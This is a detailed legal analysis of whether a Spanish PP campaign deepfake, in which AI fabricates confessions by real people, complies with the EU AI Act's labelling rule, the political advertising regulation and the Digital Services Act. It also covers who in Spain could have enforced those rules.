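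A notice in the post's text would be easier to see on some platforms than on others. On X, the text normally appears above the video, so a short first line saying that AI made the video would be hard to miss. Instagram and TikTok place the text below the picture or over its lower part and often shorten it, which could hide the notice until the viewer taps. The notice would also disappear if someone downloaded the video and sent it to a WhatsApp group. Under the code, an ordinary deepfake should carry its label on the picture or in something equivalent, such as an overlay that the platform displays there, but for satire a visible line beside the video could be enough.

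A caption in the last two seconds comes too late. By then the viewer has heard all six confessions, and many viewers will have moved on before seeing it. The code mentions end credits as a possible place for a disclosure in creative works, but the same passage requires disclosure by the time of first exposure. End credits make sense for a film whose audience has already learned about the AI from a poster or programme note, but a clip in a social media feed has no such introduction.

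A readable caption from the first frame to the last satisfies both rules. People who start watching halfway through still see it, and it stays in the clip when somebody cuts out a single confession and reposts it. The caption can use plain Spanish words instead of the EU icon, provided that viewers can read them against every background.

### The notice that the PP used

The real video has the same form as the fourth version, but its caption was much harder to see, so it is harder to decide than any of the four.

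The notice's plain, accurate wording counts in the PP's favour. The notice was also part of the picture and apparently stayed there throughout the confessions, so the party met the requirement on timing.

Viewers may not have noticed the words. On a phone, the capitals were somewhat smaller than the ordinary text in most apps, and a person who looked for them could probably have read them if they had stood out. But they were semi-transparent, and viewers were also following a face, a voice and a joke. The Guardian's journalist spotted the words, but was writing about the video and had reason to look closely. A casual viewer was less likely to do so.

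The notice's position was also a problem, because TikTok and Instagram usually display the account name and the post's text over the lower part of a vertical video. Token Runner measured the video file, not how much of the notice remained visible in each app. If the account name and text covered the notice, many viewers on these two platforms may have been unable to see it. It may have been easier to see on X. A regulator could therefore reach different conclusions about the same file on different platforms.

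Measuring the contrast would also help. The code recommends the WCAG 2.1 web accessibility guidelines, which set a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. Semi-transparent lettering over a moving picture could pass in one scene and fail in the next. The guidelines may not bind a party's social media post, but they would give a regulator a firmer basis for judgement than an impression. It would be better still to show people the video once on a phone and then ask whether they had seen a notice.

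The caption might not satisfy the lighter rule for satire. That rule allows a discreet notice in order to protect the work, but the PP could have made the words twice as tall and fully opaque without covering anybody's face or doing much to spoil the jokes. The faintness seems to have achieved little except making the notice harder to see.

There is perhaps a 70% chance that this notice falls short. Combined with the 90% chance that the video was a deepfake and the 90% chance that the PP was its deployer, this gives a little under a 60% chance that the party broke article 50. These are rough estimates, and they would change most with evidence of how the notice looked inside each app and whether ordinary viewers saw it.

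### What lawyers and academics have said

Public comments on the video have mostly concerned satire and the ethics of campaigning. It is unclear whether any of the lawyers whom El País consulted examined article 50 in detail. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, most of them saw nothing illegal in the video, partly because it carried an AI label. That reason addresses whether the PP disclosed its use of AI, but not whether viewers could see the disclosure, which is the point on which the PP is most vulnerable legally. The lawyers' view is compatible with a breach of the AI Act if they were thinking mainly of defamation, where even a faint notice might help to show a lack of malice.

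The academics' disagreement matters more for classifying the video. Íñigo Navarro thought the context made the fakery obvious, which would support the PP's position on satire and, to some extent, on whether the video was a deepfake. José Javier Olivas regarded the video as disinformation. His view was closer to that of the minister Óscar López, who thought people unfamiliar with AI could easily take it for real. Under the Commission's approach, the video could still be a deepfake even if Navarro was right about most viewers, because people unfamiliar with AI also count.

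Juan Antonio Lascuraín's distinction between legality and ethics applies here too. A larger caption would have satisfied article 50, but it would not have addressed Olivas's objection to putting words in other people's mouths.

### Why labelling is not a ban

The law firm Paul, Weiss, writing about the rules in general, stresses that article 50 requires transparency about AI and does not restrict its use. Its requirements don't depend on whether the people in a deepfake consented, whether the accusations against them are fair, or whether an election is under way. The PP could have complied by publishing the same six confessions with a readable caption.

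Other parts of the Act are stricter but fit this case poorly. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It would be very hard to prove that a 45-second video full of puns seriously impaired voters' ability to decide and caused significant harm, although a critic might argue that a fake confession distorts how people vote.

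The Act also treats AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which brings extensive duties. This classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so an ordinary video generator does not become high-risk just because a party uses it for propaganda. In any case, the rules for such stand-alone high-risk systems did not yet apply in October because the Omnibus had postponed them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

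A label does not make an otherwise unlawful deepfake lawful. The European Commission says deployers must still respect data protection law and people's rights over their image and voice, even when the work is satirical. Gómez could therefore lose a complaint about labelling but win a civil claim over her cloned face, or the reverse.

Article 50(4) requires the deployer to disclose that content is artificial. The Act did not require the PP to add that Gómez never made the confession. Viewers could not infer this from the label "Content generated with AI", because an artificial recording can repeat words that somebody really said.

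## Who in Spain can enforce the AI Act's labelling rule?

When the PP posted the video, almost certainly nobody in Spain could have fined it for breaking the AI Act's labelling rule. The rule applied, but Spain had not passed a law setting penalties for breaches. The obvious enforcer, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), could have done little more than ask the party questions or criticise its notice.

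A government bill would have filled the gap. It was still in Congress in the summer of 2026 and lapsed when parliament was dissolved, about two weeks before the PP posted the video.

### What the Act leaves to member states

The AI Act leaves most of its enforcement to national authorities. Under article 70, each country must name at least one market surveillance authority to check that the companies and organisations covered by the Act comply with it. The term comes from product safety law, where such authorities take dangerous toys or machines off the market. Many of their powers therefore concern faulty products and are poorly suited to a video whose only fault under the Act was a faint caption.

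Article 99 requires each country to set penalties, up to fixed maximums. For a breach of article 50, the maximum is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A political party is probably not a company in this sense, so the €15 million maximum would apply. Any fine must be proportionate, and a small caption on a 45-second video would not justify a fine near the maximum.

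Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so Gómez, the PSOE or a voter with no connection to the case could have complained about the PP's notice.

Other EU countries were also running late. The EU's legislators acknowledged delays in setting up national governance in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), an August dossier on the Spanish bill by researchers at the Congreso de los Diputados, compares several countries. Germany had passed a law covering authorities and penalties on 28 July, five days before the labelling duty began. Ireland had named its authorities in July 2025, but its bill on penalties only reached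 parliament in June 2026. France and Italy were still working on their rules. A German party that posted the same video in October would have faced a real risk of a fine.

### What AESIA could do

Parliament authorised AESIA in the budget law for 2022, and the government approved the agency's statute in August 2023 through Royal Decree 729/2023. The agency is based in A Coruña, Galicia, and belongs to the ministry for digital transformation. Its statute makes it responsible for any inspections and sanctions that EU law assigns to it.

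A royal decree isn't enough for a fine, because it comes from the government, and in Spain only a law, or a decree-law with the same rank, can define an administrative offence and its penalty. When the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital announced the bill in *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), it said that the power to impose penalties required a law setting out the offences, the penalties and the procedure.

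A lawyer for one of the six people imitated probably could not secure a fine under the AI Act alone. The Act is binding law and states both the duty and the maximum fine, but article 99 tells member states to lay down the penalties. In a 2004 case about counterfeit goods passing through Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a court could not impose criminal penalties for breaching an EU regulation if national law provided none. That ruling concerned criminal law, but article 25 of the Spanish Constitution applies the same principle to administrative offences.

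Spain faced a similar problem in 2018, when the EU's data protection regulation began to apply before the Spanish law adapting to it was ready. The government passed a decree-law that July to cover penalties and procedure in the meantime. It does not appear to have done the same for the AI Act. There is perhaps a 5% chance that the courts would have upheld an AESIA fine over the video.

It is less clear whether AESIA was formally Spain's market surveillance authority for article 50. The bill would have designated it, which suggests that no earlier law had done so. The government may have named AESIA to the European Commission in the meantime, but that would not have given the agency the power to impose fines.

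AESIA could still have written to the PP, asked how the party made the video and said publicly that the notice was too faint. A letter alone might have persuaded the party to post a version with a larger caption. But Óscar López, whose ministry oversaw AESIA, had already condemned the video on television. Any criticism from his agency in the weeks before an election would have looked partisan, even if it was sound.

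### The Spanish bill

The cabinet approved a first draft of the bill on 11 March 2025. López said that people could use AI to spread hoaxes and lies and "attack our democracy", according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley para un uso* (2025). eSmartCity (2025) reported that the government planned to use an urgent procedure and that the public had until 26 March to comment. However, the cabinet did not approve the final text until 26 May 2026.

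Congress sent the bill to its economic committee on 8 June and gave members until 30 June to propose amendments, according to the official text, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). It was still a bill in August. It had to pass both chambers in September to survive, and there is no sign that it did. It therefore lapsed in early October, along with the bill on honour and image.

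The government changed the rules on deepfakes and elections between the draft and the bill:

| | Draft, March 2025 | Bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fine for an unlabelled deepfake | €7.5 million or 2% of turnover | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
| Lowest fine | €500,000 or 1% of turnover | None stated |
| Authority for deepfake labels | Probably AESIA | AESIA |
| Authority for high-risk AI systems used in elections | Central Electoral Board (JEC) | AESIA |

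Both versions treated an unlabelled deepfake as a serious infringement, the middle of three grades. In 2025 the ministry described the offence as including AI videos of real people saying things they had never said, which matches the PP's video almost exactly. The bill also covered unclear labels, because it referred to article 50(5), so the words at the bottom of the PP's video would not by themselves have been a defence.

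Removing the minimum fine would have mattered more to the PP than the maximum. The minimum of half a million euros is a heavy penalty for lettering that was too small, and AESIA might have dropped the case rather than impose it. Under the bill, AESIA could have set a modest fine based on the number of people affected, the harm, and the party's intentions and willingness to put things right.

The bill capped fines at €7.5 million, half the AI Act's ceiling, although the government wrote in the preamble that the bill's limits matched article 99. The European Commission might have objected. The drafting was also careless in places. For example, the bill cited the wrong paragraph of article 50 for the offence of failing to add a machine-readable mark, though it cited the right one for the offence covering deployers such as the PP.

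### Would the electoral board have been in charge?

The draft of March 2025 would have given the Central Electoral Board (JEC) a role in supervising AI, but probably not over the PP's video. According to the ministry, the JEC would have overseen prohibited AI systems that affected democratic processes and high-risk systems used in elections. AESIA would have handled the remaining cases. The PP's duty to label its video came from the Act's transparency rules, which apply whether or not a system falls into either category.

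The best argument for the JEC's involvement would have been that the PP had turned an ordinary video generator into a tool for influencing voters. Under article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on a provider's duties, but making one campaign clip hardly changes a system's purpose. The argument would be stronger if the party's AI team had built its own system for producing election propaganda, though the EU had postponed the high-risk rules anyway.

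By May 2026, the government had dropped the JEC altogether. La Moncloa's presentation, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), calls AESIA the "referee" of the new arrangements and omits the JEC from the list of other authorities. The bill would have amended the electoral law to make AESIA responsible for high-risk systems meant to influence elections or voters. The preamble does not explain the change, but a likely reason is that the JEC has few technical staff.

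AESIA understood the technology but answered to a minister. The AI Act requires special guarantees of independence for authorities that supervise high-risk systems in elections. The bill therefore gave the government six months to start turning AESIA into a body that takes no instructions from anyone, and AESIA would not have become responsible for supervising election systems until that reform took effect.

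The bill did not also delay AESIA's power over deepfake labels, which would have taken effect the day after the law was published, while AESIA still belonged to López's ministry. If the bill had passed in September, a Socialist minister's agency could have opened a case against the main opposition party during an election. It would have been wiser to delay both powers until the reform, or to leave campaign videos to the JEC with technical help from AESIA.

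### A complaint in October 2026

It is unclear whether anyone complained to AESIA about the video, or whether AESIA or the European Commission commented on it.

If Gómez had complained on 23 October that the notice was too faint to read, AESIA would have been the natural place to start. It could have accepted her letter, looked at the video and perhaps asked the PP for its side. It could not have taken the complaint further, because it had no offence to charge the party with and no penalty to impose.

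The data protection agency (AEPD) could have imposed a fine, but only for misuse of Gómez's personal data, and the size of the caption would have mattered little, if at all. The AI bill would not have changed this, since it gave the AEPD responsibility mainly for biometric systems and border control.

The JEC would have stopped even earlier, because it enforces electoral law and no Spanish law had given it any power under the AI Act. It might have been worth the PSOE citing article 50 in its own complaint to show that the video lacked transparency. But the JEC could have replied that another authority should decide whether the PP had breached the Act, even though no other authority could punish the party.

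López's ministry could not fine anyone either. The government could have tried to set penalties by decree-law, but the Constitution does not allow decree-laws to affect general electoral law, and the PP would have argued that this one did. The decree-law also could not have punished a video that was already out. The government would have deserved criticism for creating a new fine for its main rival five weeks before a vote.

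The European Commission supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models. The law firm ECIJA's *El Parlamento Europeo y el Consejo aprueban el Ómnibus digital sobre IA* (2026) reports that the Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for some AI systems. If the PP used one of those systems, the AI Office might have questioned the company that made it, but Spain most likely remained responsible for enforcing the party's own duty to label the video. The Commission could also have taken Spain to the Court of Justice for failing to set penalties, but such cases take years and would not have affected the PP.

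If the bill had been in force, the complaint would have gone further, though not quickly. AESIA would have run a single office for complaints and had up to 18 months to decide a serious case, so a case it opened in late October 2026 could have lasted until April 2028. Complaining would not have made Gómez a party to the proceedings. The PP could have halved its fine by admitting the breach and paying early.

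AESIA could have acted sooner by requiring the party to correct the notice. The bill allowed urgent provisional measures, even before a case formally began, if they were proportionate. Most of its examples concerned AI systems, such as switching one off or warning its users, but the list was not exhaustive. AESIA's most useful step would have been to order the PP to replace the caption within a day or two, which would have restricted the party's speech far less than an order to remove the video.

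A future law could not punish the PP for posting the video in October 2026. But if the post were still online when the law took effect, AESIA could argue that the breach was continuing, because article 50 requires a clear notice the first time each viewer sees the video. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument. The party could avoid the risk by deleting the post or adding a readable caption.

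## Do EU rules on political advertising and online platforms apply to the video?

The EU's rules on political advertising required little or nothing of the PP when it posted the video free of charge on its own accounts. If the party had paid a platform to promote the video, the platform would have had to label it as a political advertisement and publish who sponsored it and how much they paid. There is no evidence that the PP paid for promotion.

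The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, applied to X, Instagram and TikTok whether or not anyone paid to promote the video. It required them to deal with risks to elections in general, but it didn't require them to remove or label this video.

### What counts as political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) governs the transparency and targeting of political advertising. It had applied in full for just over a year when the PP posted the video. According to the European Commission's *New EU rules on political advertising come into effect* (2025), the regulation aims to let people recognise political advertisements, see who is paying for them and find out whether they themselves were targeted.

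Article 3(2) defines political advertising broadly. It covers preparing, publishing or spreading a message by any means, if the service is "normally provided for remuneration or through in-house activities" or forms part of a contracted advertising campaign. The message must also either come from a political actor, such as a party, or be "liable and designed" to influence an election or a vote on legislation. Journalism under editorial control and opinions people express in a personal capacity don't count.

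The PP's video fits this definition. *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes in-house activities as those where a party produces and distributes its own material without outsourcing the work. The PP therefore couldn't escape the definition by saying that its own AI team had made the video. Calling the video satire wouldn't help either, because the regulation has no exception for satire.

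But most of the regulation's duties apply only to political advertising *services*, which is a much narrower term.

### The unpaid post

Article 3(5) excludes an online platform's service from the definition of a political advertising service when it is "provided without consideration" for "the specific message". X, Instagram and TikTok normally host posts for free, so they were not selling the PP a political advertising service. Recital 47 also exempts "content uploaded by a user" from the transparency rules if the platform spreads it free of charge, unless a third party has paid the user.

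Producing the video in-house doesn't make the transparency rules apply to it. According to recital 24, in-house activities are "solely relevant for Chapter III", which deals with targeting, while the rules on labels are in Chapter II. The recital is not binding in itself, but it agrees with article 3(5), and a court would probably follow it.

Small payments related to the post would not necessarily change this. If the PP paid for an X subscription, it wasn't paying for the specific message. If it paid an agency to write and produce the video, the agency would have had to keep records of the job for seven years, but a free post on the party's account would probably still need no label. Paying influencers to share the video would make more difference, because they would then be publishing a political advertisement for money.

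Chapter III could still apply to the unpaid post. It restricts "ad-delivery techniques", which use personal data to increase the reach of a political advertisement, and generally requires the viewer's explicit and separate consent. TikTok's feed uses data about each viewer to decide which videos to show, so the definition, read literally, could cover a party's unpaid video whenever the feed recommends it.

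That reading would require special consent before a platform could recommend almost any party's post, and the EU's legislators probably did not mean to go so far. The European data protection authorities were still preparing guidelines on this chapter in spring 2026. Even if the literal reading is right, the platforms would probably bear most of the responsibility, since they decide how their feeds rank posts.

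### The same video as a paid advertisement

If the PP had paid X to show the video to more people, X would have been receiving money for the specific message. The exclusion in article 3(5) would no longer have applied, and the regulation would have given each side its own duties:

- The PP would have been the *sponsor*, the person or body on whose behalf an advertisement appears. It would have had to declare truthfully that the advertisement was political and supply the information needed for the label.
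- X would have been a *provider* of political advertising services. It would have had to ask for that declaration, keep records for seven years and give information to the authorities on request.
- X would also have been the *publisher*, because it would have shown the advertisement to the public. Publishers are responsible for the label and for a longer transparency notice.

Article 11 requires the label to include "a statement that it is a political advertisement", the sponsor's identity and the election concerned. The label must be prominent and stay in place when people share the advertisement. The transparency notice, which may be behind a link, adds details such as the amount paid, whether the money came from public or private sources, and whether it came from outside the EU.

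A transparency notice identifies who is behind an advertisement, whereas the AI Act's disclosure concerns how the content was made. The notice has to mention AI only when an AI system helps to target or deliver the advertisement, so it doesn't have to disclose that AI generated the faces and voices. A paid version of the PP's video would therefore have needed both a political advertising label and an AI disclosure. The AI disclosure would have been more useful to most viewers, because the PP's name was already on the account.

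The regulation also does not regulate the content of advertisements. X would have had to stop running the advertisement if the PP had supplied incomplete information about itself or its spending and failed to correct it, but the invented confessions would not have been a reason to stop it under these rules.

### Did the PP pay to promote it?

The PP probably did not pay to promote the video, though this is not known for certain. The electoral law bans advertising in digital media before the official campaign, which gave the party a good reason not to. The video also got a great deal of free publicity from newspapers and angry Socialists. A million views on X is not surprising for a national party's most controversial post of the election, so the view count is not evidence of payment.

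The platforms' own policies made paid promotion harder still. Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU before the regulation took full effect in October 2025. Google complained that the regulation's definition of political advertising covered so many issues that such ads would be "difficult to reliably identify at scale". Bressanelli and Bernardi describe this as avoiding risk, and report that some people doubted that a company with Google's resources was unable to identify them. Both bans were in place when the briefing appeared in May 2026, and most likely still were in October.

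TikTok announced a worldwide ban on paid political advertisements in 2019. X, then called Twitter, did the same that year but began to relax its ban in 2023. It is unclear which political advertisements X allowed in Spain in October 2026. If the PP paid a platform, it was most likely X.

Bressanelli and Bernardi report that during Hungary's parliamentary election campaign, political advertisements still appeared on platforms that had banned them, so a platform's ban doesn't prove that nobody paid to promote the video. There is perhaps a 10% chance that the PP paid to promote it on at least one platform.

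Whether the PP paid to promote the video is harder to check than it should be. The EU is supposed to have a public repository of all online political advertisements, but the European Commission was still building it in September 2026, and Google had deleted seven years of European political advertisements from its own archive. Journalists and political parties can ask a provider for its records of a political advertisement, free of charge, and should normally get an answer within a month. The PSOE could therefore have asked X whether the PP had paid. Spain's Court of Auditors may also find any payment in the parties' election accounts, which are due in March or early April 2027.

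The bans may have made the regulation less useful in cases like this one. A party that can't buy advertisements on Instagram has more reason to make videos that people will share for free, such as a shocking deepfake of the prime minister's wife, and those videos don't have to carry the label and notice.

### Who would have enforced the advertising rules?

The regulation divides supervision among several authorities. Article 22 makes existing data protection authorities responsible for the targeting rules, so the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) has that role without any further decision by the government. It can punish breaches with fines as high as those under the GDPR.

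For online platforms, article 22 gives a coordinating role to each country's Digital Services Coordinator. Spain's is the competition regulator, the CNMC, which the government chose in January 2024 (esmartcity.es, 2024). The coordinating role does not by itself allow the CNMC to punish a party. Spain also had to designate an independent authority to supervise sponsors and other advertising businesses, and it is unclear whether it had done so by October 2026.

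Spain could have chosen the Central Electoral Board (JEC), since the regulation lets countries designate an electoral authority. AESIA would have been a poor choice while it belonged to a ministry, because the chosen authority must be free of political pressure.

Ireland named three authorities in October 2025, a day before the regulation took full effect. According to the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, Hungary's justice ministry confirmed in January 2026 that the country had neither an authority nor a system of penalties. The organisation concluded that the transparency duties could not be enforced there in practice, although the regulation applied directly. Spain would have had the same difficulty if it had no penalties of its own, much as it did with the AI Act.

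A complaint about a paid advertisement on X would probably have gone to the Irish authorities anyway. Article 23 gives jurisdiction over both sponsors and providers of advertising services to the country where the provider is established. X, Meta and TikTok all run their European businesses from Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, explains in *Transparency & Targeting of Political Advertising Regulation* that it supervises platforms with their main establishment in Ireland.

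A Spanish authority could have passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart, which would have had up to a month to reply with its assessment. If the Spanish authority had done so on 22 October, the reply might not have come until a week before the vote. The maximum fine for a sponsor is 6% of its annual income or budget. The regulation treats missing labels as particularly serious in the last month before an election. That month began on 29 October, eight days after the PP posted the video.

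### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

The DSA places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a group that includes X, Instagram and TikTok. Article 34 requires them to identify and assess the systemic risks their services create, including harm to public debate and elections. Article 35 requires them to address those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

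Under article 35, a platform's measures "may include" prominently marking deepfakes of real people and giving users an easy way to point them out. Because the wording is "may include", a platform can choose other measures if they deal with the risk well enough.

These duties concern how a platform works across millions of posts. X could miss the PP's video and still comply if it had a good system for marking deepfakes, and without a proper system it could be in breach even if it happened to label this one. The European Commission, which has exclusive power to enforce these duties against the largest platforms, would therefore need evidence of a wider failure, of which the PP's video could be one example.

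The Commission's 2024 election guidelines for large platforms recommend that platforms prevent people from misusing advertising systems to spread deceptive AI content about elections. They also recommend that platforms that ban political advertisements check that the ban works. Neither recommendation would have helped much with an unpaid post.

Platforms have a duty to remove content mainly when it is illegal. Under article 16 of the DSA, anyone can report illegal content to a platform, which must decide on the report carefully and objectively. The platform can lose its protection from liability if it leaves content online after a report that makes the illegality apparent to a careful company without a detailed legal examination. Whether the video unlawfully used Gómez's image depends on how a court weighs her rights against satire, so a report from her would almost certainly have failed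 this test. Díez would have had a better argument over the line about thugs, but a platform couldn't easily know what evidence the PP had.

The faint AI notice would not have changed whether a platform should treat the video as illegal. According to the AI Act's recitals, the duty to label AI content should not influence that decision.

Platforms can also remove lawful posts that break their own terms, but they must take users' freedom of expression into account. Deleting a message from Spain's main opposition party five weeks before an election would have been a serious step for a foreign company. A clear label, placed where the platform's own buttons and text didn't cover it, would have been a better response. It would have made up for the PP's small lettering and left the video intact.

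Spanish authorities had only a limited role in this. The CNMC certifies "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority. The AEPD is the competent authority for data protection matters under the DSA, according to the official gazette, BOE (2026). In May 2025 the Commission decided to take Spain to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to give the CNMC the powers it needed under the DSA.

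### What the platforms did with the video

None of the three platforms is known to have labelled the video, restricted it or taken it down. The post on X was still online a week after the PP published it. The total of about two million views is probably too low for that date, because it includes first-day figures for Instagram and TikTok.

It is also unclear whether X users added a Community Note, a short correction or explanation that appears under a post. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. A note saying that AI had generated the six confessions might have been published, since the PP admitted this, but one about whether Gómez deserved her university chair would have been unlikely to get enough support.

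Díez asked a court to have the video removed, but it is not known whether she, Gómez or the PSOE also reported it to the platforms. If a platform had restricted the post, it would have had to send the PP a statement of reasons. Platforms must also submit these statements to a public EU database, although entries are hard to trace to particular posts. A restriction would also have given the PP good reason to complain publicly that a technology company was censoring it, but no such complaint is known.
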